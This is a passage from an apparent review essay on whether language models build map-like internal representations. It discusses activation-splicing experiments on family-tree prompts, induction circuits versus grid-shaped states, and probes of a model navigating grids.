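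The planners can't have relied on the listed links alone, though. A walk that visits each of the grid's 16 places once uses only 15 of its 24 roads, and the original planner had to infer the other nine to find every shortest path. It evidently combined the moves somehow, and the erasure test suggests it did so later, or more gradually, than the random-walk model did.

### Splicing two prompts together

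In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) asked the same question about 11 open-weight language models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, none specially trained for the tasks. Each prompt stated two links between three people, places or things, and the model had to answer a question in one word, without writing out any reasoning. The 14 settings included family trees, age comparisons, places east or west of each other, and genes that activate or repress other genes. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters could usually infer the unstated link, even with invented names.

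Their main experiment uses the fact that the same sentence can produce different states after different earlier text. In the family-tree version, it works like this:

1. Record the model's states as it reads "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol."
2. Record its states for "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." Only the first link has changed.
3. Take the first set of states and replace the part from "has daughter" in the second sentence up to "Carol" with the same part of the second set.
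4. Ask a question and make the model answer from the spliced states.

The instructions specified that everyone was female, so Carol is Alice's granddaughter in the first prompt and her sister in the second. If the model stores single links, the transplanted states record only that Carol is Beth's daughter, which is true in both prompts. It should then join this to the original first link and call Carol a granddaughter. If the model combines the links while reading, the transplanted states already place Carol in Alice's generation, and it should call her a sister.

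Across the models and settings, the answers mostly matched the original prompt, which indicates that the models were joining links when they received the question (composition at query time).

The settings about places are a weaker test than the one about exact age differences. If the library is east of the museum and the museum is east of the station, the library is east of the station. Reversing the first link leaves the answer open, so a model that has worked out the positions should answer "Unknown". But the models often failed to do this even for ordinary prompts that left the answer open. With exact age differences, the reversed version still has a definite answer. If Alice is a year older than Beth and Beth is a year older than Carol, Alice is two years older than Carol. Reversing the first link makes Alice and Carol the same age. Qin and colleagues report the same general pattern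 in this setting.

### More than a list of sentences

Another splice showed that the links aren't completely separate. The researchers replaced the state at the first "Beth" with the state at "Eve" from a prompt about an unrelated family. As expected, the model treated Eve as Alice's daughter. It also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, although the second sentence still named Beth as Carol's mother.

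The model had therefore recorded, before any question was asked, that the daughter in one sentence and the mother in the other were the same person. Eve took that person's place throughout the family. When asked to name Alice's daughter, the model split its probability between Beth and Eve, as if both names were attached to one role.

This kind of experiment builds on *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), which proposed that a model gives an entity and its attribute a shared tag and later matches the tags. Qin and colleagues found that the state at a name is roughly a sum,

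$$a(\text{name}, \text{role}) \approx \phi(\text{name}) + \psi(\text{role}),$$

where $\phi$ gives the part that depends on the name and $\psi$ the part that depends on the role. Adding the difference between two roles made people swap places in the family.

On Shea's question of what counts as a map, the models go a step beyond Camp's list of recorded pairs because they also store the fact that two links share a member. This gives them a small graph, but they haven't computed where each person stands relative to everyone else.

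### Exceptions in family trees

Swapping the roles of the two prompts produced an exception. The original prompt now said that Alice had mother Beth, and the transplanted states came from the prompt in which Alice had daughter Beth. Gemma-3-27B followed the transplanted states on some questions, treating Carol as Alice's granddaughter, but followed the original prompt on another question about the same spliced states.

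The splice also disrupted the answer about whether Beth was Carol's mother, even though she was in both prompts. The transplanted states may have carried a copy of the other prompt's first link, but that link was between Alice and Beth, so copying it wouldn't explain this disruption.

Worked-out positions explain the result better. If positions count generations downwards from Alice, Beth is at −1 and Carol at 0 in the original prompt, while Beth is at 1 and Carol at 2 in the other prompt. The spliced states combine Beth at −1 with Carol at 2. This puts Beth and Carol three generations apart, so they no longer look like mother and daughter.

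Another exception appeared in Llama-3.1-70B without the swap. Its states at the second relation word, such as "daughter", also depended on both links, while those at the final name depended mainly on the latest link. The model therefore seems to use both kinds of composition, and Qin and colleagues don't know what determines which one it uses for a question.

Other work suggests that language models have some of what a layout requires. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied a small Llama model reading short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table." After they reduced the model's internal states to three dimensions, the direction for a diagonal relation was on average only 6° from the sum of the directions for its two parts, such as "above" and "left", compared with 67° in the full state space. The text stated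 these relations outright, so the result doesn't show that the model works out the position of an object two links away.

### False memories that work in one direction

Qin and colleagues also traced how a model gets from a name to a role and back. Attention stores a key and a value at each position. Later positions use the key to find the information and receive the value. To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", the model must use Beth's name to find her role, follow a link to her mother's role, and retrieve the name attached to it. Names must therefore be in the keys for the first step and in the values for the last.

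To check this, the researchers averaged out the names in selected keys and values. The models still answered correctly when names remained only in the keys of the earlier layers and the values of the later layers, but failed with the opposite arrangement. In Gemma-3-27B, about 1% of the keys and values were enough to answer the family questions.

The researchers then replaced the selected values that supplied Alice's name with values from a prompt in which Daisy had the same role. The model still answered Beth when asked for Alice's daughter, but it answered Daisy when asked for Beth's mother. The edit did not change the keys, so the model could still find Alice's role from her name, but it got the wrong name when it looked up the name from the role.

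The model had one graph of the family, but a fault in retrieving one name led it to give two answers that no single family tree fits. A researcher who tested only the answers for consistency might conclude that the model had no shared record of the family. Contradictory answers about a route and its reverse could have the same cause. The missing-road test is safer because it looks for a pattern over many pairs, though such faults could obscure that pattern too.

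Swapping roles gave unexpected results in the three settings about places, and false memories did so in two of them. Qin and colleagues suspect that later words hold backup copies of the information, which the edits left unchanged. If so, removing the road E-G from a model's states might not stop the model from using it, even if the model uses a map, because another copy would remain.

### Why some models wait for the question

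*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also found, in an experiment with more objects, that language models work out what is in a box only once they are asked about it. The prompts list the contents of seven boxes, then add, remove or move objects, and end by asking what is in one box. At the last word before CodeLlama-13B's answer, probes identified whether an object was in that box with almost 90% accuracy (chance was about 50%). Probes for which box held each object stayed below 30% (chance was about 12%).

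The last word might be the wrong place to look for a complete record, since the model needs only one box there, but Tang and colleagues also found no updated contents at the words describing each change. The model seemed to gather the relevant changes in parallel after identifying which box it needed.

This shortcut causes errors that a proper record would prevent. If the hat is in Box 3 and the prompt says to remove the hat from Box 0, nothing should change. In such cases, CodeLlama-13B omitted the hat from Box 3's contents 84% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B did so 49% of the time. The models mark the hat as removed without tying the mark to a box. A notice that closes the road E-G might cause a similar error if the model also treated G as unavailable from F.

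Models can learn to join changes as they read. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to give the order of a set of objects after every rearrangement in a sequence. The models learned to combine neighbouring rearrangements into blocks whose length doubled with each layer:

$$h_{t,l} = a_{t-2^l+1}\cdots a_t.$$

Here $a_t$ is the rearrangement at position $t$, and $h_{t,l}$ is the combined result available there after layer $l$. Small search networks merge paths by the same kind of doubling. Some of the models also used a shortcut to rule out half of the possible orders.

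The training target probably explains much of the difference. These models had to give the current order at every step, and Baumgartner and colleagues' random-walk model had to predict the next place throughout its walk. Both needed the combined result while reading, whereas the planners needed it only when they wrote a path. Ordinary text rarely requires a model to work out how every pair of people or places is related. Tang and colleagues suggest another reason. Their prompts name the objects in every change, so a model can often find the right object without tracking the boxes.

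### Finding a link in a longer list

If a model stores separate links, it must find the right ones to answer a question. The order in which the links are listed seems to affect how it finds them. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists of four facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat", and measured how their internal states changed when the question was about the second fact instead of the first. Adding the average change to a question about the first fact of a new list should make the model answer with the second. Across all such changes between the four facts, this worked 84% of the time in a Qwen model, 54% in a Gemma model and 36% in a Llama model. Random changes of the same size almost never worked.

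The models therefore seem to look up a fact partly by its place in the list. This complicates Qin and colleagues' account of abstract roles, because their prompts always introduced the three people in the order they appear in the chain. A tag for "the second person mentioned" would fit the results as well as a tag for Beth's role in the family. They ruled out a dependence on exact token positions, but not on order of mention. Reversing the order of the two sentences would help distinguish these explanations.

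Looking up links by their order becomes less reliable as the list grows. Zhou found that the internal addresses of later facts were crowded together, while the first was the easiest to reach. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that, in nine models, lookup by position works well at the beginning and end of a context but poorly in the middle, where models rely more on other cues. This suggests an experiment for the eight-place town. If a model makes the errors expected from a missing E-G road, the researcher can move that road to the top of the list. If the model then gets all nine affected routes right, it had trouble finding the road, but its method of joining roads was sound.

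### A map that still has to be searched

Qin and colleagues found a representation that they call a cognitive map. It is map-like, but the model answers from it by following links from one person to the next, which the researchers describe as resembling "retrospective search over a graph-like representation". A model can therefore have a map and still search it for every answer.

This supports one explanation of poor direct answers. A model that knows the road from C to E but fails on the route from A to H may have stored every road but be unable to join four of them in its layers, which some small trained networks can do.

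Written reasoning makes the distinction between stored links and a worked-out layout even less clear. Qin and colleagues point out that the states at the words a model writes are available to later words, just like the states at the prompt. If the model writes "G is three roads from A", it can use that new link in the next step or the next question, so it extends the map while searching it. By the end of a long chain of thought, a model that began with eight separate roads could have a nearly complete table of distances, partly in the text and partly in the states at that text.

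The splicing experiments are limited mainly by their size. Three people make three pairs, and the prompt states two of them, so the models have to work out only one relationship. The eight-place town has 28 pairs, and the road list leaves 20 to work out. A chain of three also has no dead ends or alternative routes, so following it doesn't require choosing a direction, which is the difficult part of searching a town. The models may even have learned from training that a daughter's daughter is a granddaughter, in which case they need only a rule for combining two words, rather than anything like a route.

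Experimenters could try the same method on the town. One prompt would begin with the road A-C and then give the other seven roads. A second prompt would begin with A-E instead, which shortens the trip from A to H from four roads to three. They would keep the states at A-C from the first prompt, take the states at the other seven roads from the second, and ask how far it is from A to H. A model that joins stored roads when asked should answer four, and one that has already worked out the distances should answer three. The model would first have to answer both ordinary prompts correctly without writing any steps, so the experiment may have to start with a smaller town.

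## Map-like patterns that a model may not use

Many studies only read a model's internal states, whereas the splicing experiments change them. Suppose a probe can use the model's state at each of the eight places to read the number of roads from that place to H. The model may compare those numbers to choose its next move, or it may choose the move from the road list in the prompt without using them. The probe would be equally accurate either way.

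In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation inert in a given context if a researcher can decode it but it plays no causal role in the model's response. A representation is deployable if it does play a causal role, and flexibly deployable if it also does so in contexts other than the one that produced it. A map has to be flexibly deployable because it must help with many questions.

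Showing that a model uses a map-like pattern requires an intervention like the position edits in the taxi model, and a question that the model can't answer without using the layout. If the model can answer by remembering a single link, a correct answer is not evidence about the rest of the map.

### A grid that appears while the model reads

Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) placed 16 unrelated words on a 4×4 grid and generated text by walking at random from word to word. In a sequence such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera", each word is a neighbour of the one before. The text never mentions a grid. Llama-3.1-8B had to predict the next word, and any neighbour of the last one counted as correct.

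For each word, the researchers averaged the model's states at its recent appearances. They then plotted the 16 averages in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. In the late layers, after enough text, the plot showed a slightly uneven grid with each word beside its neighbours. When the words came from a ring, the plot showed a ring, although the model had seen only random pairs of neighbours.

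Park and colleagues measured the fit between the states and the grid with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2.$$

Here $h_i$ is the average state for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if two words are neighbours and 0 if they aren't. Low energy means neighbours have similar states. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. Park and colleagues concluded that the reorganised states allow the model to do the task well. The timing fits that conclusion, but it would also fit if the pattern were a side effect of an early stage of the computation.

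### Remembering which word came next

Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that the map-like pattern is a side effect. An induction circuit is a well-known mechanism for repeating pairs of words. If "bird" came after "apple" earlier in the text, the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours on the grid, so this rule gives valid answers without using the grid.

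The circuit consists of two kinds of attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each layer's attention. Previous-token heads copy information about each word to the position of the word after it. Induction heads then use this information to find what followed earlier appearances of the current word. Arditi ranked the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B by how strongly they showed each behavior and set the outputs of the top ones to zero.

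Accuracy here means the total probability that the model gives to valid neighbours. It was about 90% with every head working. Removing 32 induction heads cut it to about 40%, and removing 32 previous-token heads cut it to about 30%. Removing 32 other heads, chosen at random, cut it to about 85%. Chance is 19%, since a word has three neighbours on average.

When Arditi removed the induction heads, the model's predictions got worse but the grid was still visible in the picture, so the pattern is not enough for good performance. Removing the previous-token heads disrupted both the grid and the predictions, so we can't tell from that result whether the model needs the pattern.

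To explain where the grid comes from, Arditi gave each word a random vector $e_i$ and mixed in the average of its neighbours' vectors:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j,$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. Previous-token heads should do roughly this, because the word before "apple" is always one of its neighbours. PCA of the random vectors showed no structure, but after one round of mixing it showed a clear grid.

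The same formula works for the eight-place town. Random vectors with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, so before mixing, every place has a similarity of about 0 to every other. After mixing, the similarities along the shortest route from A are:

| Place | Roads from A | Similarity to A (cosine) |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0.67 |
| E | 2 | 0.17 |
| G | 3 | 0 |
| H | 4 | 0 |

The mixed vectors don't distinguish three roads from four. PCA can still arrange all the places in one picture, because it fits every pair at once. The researcher's method would then be joining the roads, which the model might never have done. This is a concrete example of Guest and Martin's objection.

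Arditi acknowledges that the toy model is a large simplification. Real heads transform what they copy, and a real network repeats the process over many layers. Previous-token heads also work from the start of the text, whereas the grid becomes clear only after many words. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) offers a fuller theory and proves that a convergence process inside the network produces these patterns from random-walk text. In both accounts, the pattern can form even if the network never uses it.

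### Does the pattern do any work?

Park and colleagues had already considered memory as an explanation. They compared the model with one that remembers a word's neighbours perfectly after seeing the word once. With $n$ words and $l$ words of text, they put its accuracy at

$$1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^l.$$

For a grid of 25 words, a perfect memory that needs only one sighting would reach 98% after 100 words of text. The model improved very slowly at first and then faster, which didn't match a memory that needs two sightings either. But this rules out only a perfect memory. An induction circuit that grows more confident with each repetition could also improve slowly.

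Park and colleagues also edited the pattern by shifting the state at the last word along the first two or three PCA directions, so that it matched the average position of a different word on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time with two directions and 68% with three, compared with 17% without the edit. They called this a partial causal role. The result strongly suggests that the pattern has some effect, but it doesn't show that the model uses the arrangement of the grid. The same directions help to tell the 16 words apart, so the edit may simply have made "apple" look like "sand", after which an induction circuit would look up what had followed "sand".

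Removing the pattern gives a similar result. jackransome's *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* reports that deleting the three directions that held most of the pattern lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting three random directions had no effect. Removing the 32 strongest copying heads lowered accuracy to 28%, and deleting the pattern as well lowered it to 20%, close to chance. jackransome concludes that the pattern is a significant part of how the copying heads contribute. This is plausible, but the control is weak. Three random directions out of 4,096 contain almost no information, while the three deleted ones help to identify the current word. A fairer control would delete three other directions along which the words differ just as much.

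Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that both mechanisms operate together. They made 200 pairs of prompts, one from a grid walk and one from a ring walk, that ended at the same word. At layer 30, replacing the final state in one prompt with the final state from the other moved the model's preference 98.7% of the way to the other graph. This large effect doesn't settle the dispute, because layer 30 is almost the end of a 32-layer network, where the state probably already contains the predicted next word, however the model arrived at it.

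The swap also favoured neighbours whose links had never appeared in the prompt receiving the new state. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as evidence against simple recall, but the new state came from a prompt of 1,400 tokens that had almost certainly shown those links many times, so it could have carried a recalled word. Their other intervention, adding the average difference between grid and ring states, is more informative. It moved predictions 45% of the way towards the grid, compared with 2% for a random direction of the same length. The same direction worked across 500 pairs, which suggests that the network holds some general signal about which graph it is reading.

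Better evidence that models learn more than word pairs comes from a grid experiment in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026). Each place had several words, and the text left out certain pairs of words from neighbouring places. The model still predicted the missing pairs, which it couldn't have done by recalling pairs alone. But it may have learned only that two words were interchangeable and used one word's neighbours for the other, which takes much less structure than a layout of the whole grid.

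### Asking for two squares down

Predicting a neighbour takes only one link from the text. Lepori and colleagues gave models tasks that require more than that. They tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13b, all with downloadable weights, on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. The models' states came to mirror these layouts, as in Park and colleagues' experiment.

Their first experiment kept the question the same but delayed the answer in one of two conditions. In the first, the walk began the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the second, the walk was in the user's message, so a few formatting tokens came between its last word and the answer. The models reliably gave a valid next word in the first condition and struggled in the second, even though the layout in their states was as good in the second, or slightly better. An induction circuit could account for the difference,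 since it responds to the most recent token, and a formatting token has no neighbours on the grid.

The second experiment, called adaptive world modeling, followed the walk with examples of an unstated rule, such as pairing each word with the word two squares below it. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. On the 4×4 grid, the models were right about 40% of the time, whether the rule was one square down or two. They mostly did worse on the other layouts.

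Even 40% is not far above what a model could score by guessing. For one square down, guessing any neighbour from the walk would score 33%. For two squares down, the 4×4 grid has eight possible pairs, and the prompt used six of them as examples. Those six pairs contain 12 of the 16 words, and the question contains a thirteenth. A model that picked one of the three remaining words at random would also be right 33% of the time, without using the grid's layout.

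When the prompt listed each word with its coordinates, some models scored above 75% on the same 4×4 tasks, so difficulty learning rules doesn't fully explain their failures. Longer walks didn't help. Lepori and colleagues also found that the layout was weaker in the states at the example words than in the states at the walk, so the models had not carried it over to the examples, where the task required it. They conclude that these representations are largely inert.

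The researchers also ran the second experiment on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, with written reasoning. These models did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when given the coordinates. They could also often identify a walk as coming from a 4×4 or 5×5 grid, which is much easier than placing every word on the grid. Reasoning didn't consistently help, since Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better without it.

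Whether a representation is inert can depend on the prompt. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can solve this kind of task after seeing complete worked examples from other worlds, each with its own walk and its own words. Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar without success, but they reused the same words in the same places and gave only three examples of the rule after each walk.

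The new demonstrations may work because they come before the final walk, so the model has already seen the kind of question that will follow when it processes the walk. In the original task, the model fixed its internal states for the walk before it saw any sign of the rule. A model may therefore build a usable layout only when earlier text indicates that it will need one. The earlier failures are good evidence that models don't always use a visible pattern, but weak evidence that they can't use such a layout.

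### Decoding a grid from GPT-OSS-20B

A map could also be too coarse to navigate by. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The model received a whole grid as text, with one token per square, and moved towards a goal one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from completely open to maze-like.

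The researchers trained probes on the model's states at the last three tokens before it began to reason. Given a state and a pair of coordinates, a probe predicted what was on that square: the traveller, the goal, a wall, open floor or padding outside the grid. On 11×11 grids, a small neural network reached 75.7%, while a linear probe reached 39.1%. The states therefore seem to contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. However, a more powerful probe can also compute more of the answer itself, which makes its success weaker evidence about the model.

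The decoded maps were blurred. The probe found the goal's square 83% to 99% of the time, depending on grid size, but it also labelled several surrounding squares as the goal. Even on 15×15 grids, its single best guess for the traveller or the goal was less than two squares off on average. It was worse at finding walls, so the maps are of little use for spotting dead ends.

Arghal and colleagues then found that, on average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on its decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% would have been right on the decoded one. They interpret this as evidence that many failures come from an inaccurate internal picture of the grid, while the model still pursues its goal.

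However, the real grid predicts the moves better. Averaged over the same grid sizes, 86.9% of moves were optimal on it. This counts against the idea that the model navigates by the decoded map, though errors in the probe could also explain it. The 57.9% match is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the four possible moves are usually optimal on an open grid, so a random move would fit an unrelated map almost half the time. The match was 88.4% on grids with few walls but only 37.4% on the maze-like ones, where usually only one move is optimal. Checking the wrong moves against maps decoded from other grids would show how much of the match is coincidence.

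Allowing for uncertainty in the probe's guesses doesn't solve this problem. The decoded maps explained more moves than the real grid did when the researchers accepted any of the probe's three, five or ten best guesses for each position, but accepting more guesses also makes more moves count as optimal.

Intervention experiments give the clearest reason to doubt that the model uses the map. Arghal and colleagues replaced states in the original run with states from a version of the grid in which the traveller or the goal stood elsewhere. Replacing them in a single layer, at the tokens where the probe had read the map, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the states were replaced in every layer at once, either at the grid's own tokens or at the token just before the answer. The map at the probed tokens may be an unused summary. There may also be backup copies of it, as Qin and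 colleagues suspected in their own experiments. Arghal and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary and leave open whether the map affects the model's moves.

### Before and after written reasoning

Arghal and colleagues also probed the states just after the model finished its written reasoning. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after, and the probe also located the traveller and the goal less accurately.

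Information about the next move changed in the opposite direction. A second kind of probe tried to read the coming moves from the states, all at once:

| What the probe had to get right | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the grid | 75% | 60% |
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

The states after reasoning were also better for predicting the next two, three or four moves together. The earlier states were better for five or more, but the probe predicted all five moves correctly only 7.3% of the time. That is well above the 0.1% expected from guessing, but far too low to read a plan from the states.

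Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning reorganises the model's representations, away from the layout and towards the next action. The results fit this suggestion, as long as it doesn't mean that reasoning erases or rewrites a map. The two measurements come from different tokens. The states from before the reasoning remain unchanged, and the model can still use them when it chooses a move. By the end of its reasoning, the model has usually settled on a move, so it has less need to represent the whole grid in its latest states.

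A researcher could test whether the model still needs the early map by leaving the written reasoning in place and blocking later tokens from drawing on anything before that reasoning. If the move stays the same, the model is working from its written conclusions. If the move changes, the model is still using the grid or something it stored while reading the grid.

### Neither a map nor a step-by-step search

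In *How do LLMs Solve Multi-step Reasoning?*, a one-page abstract from the Cognitive Science Society's annual conference, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) suggest that a model may navigate without an internal map or step-by-step search. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a graph navigation task and looked for signs of breadth-first or depth-first search in its layers. The sequences of places they extracted from successive layers did not support either type of search.

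Eberle and colleagues instead found two gradual changes. As the model processed the prompt, its attention shifted in a cascade towards the correct path. Across the layers, its states for the goal and for a competing destination moved apart. They conclude that the model doesn't seem to rely on an accurate map or step-by-step search, and depends more on "policy-dependent shifts". A policy is a rule for choosing the next move, so this would resemble following a stored route, except that the model would have to adapt the route to a graph described in the prompt.

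The abstract doesn't support a conclusion that broad. It gives no accuracy, graph sizes or number of trials, and it reports no interventions. Without the accuracy, it's unclear whether the results describe how the model finds routes or how it fails to find them. Attention patterns also only show where a model draws information from, and the model may make little use of that information.

Ruling out breadth-first and depth-first search leaves other kinds of search. The small networks studied by Brinkmann and colleagues and by Saparov and colleagues worked backwards from the goal or merged many paths at once. Neither method would expand places in breadth-first or depth-first order from the starting point. Merging could even look like a gradual shift, as the correct branch comes within reach of the goal and its competitor doesn't. Eberle and colleagues' observations are a good reason to look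 beyond the two standard algorithms, but a model that searches by merging paths could produce both observations.
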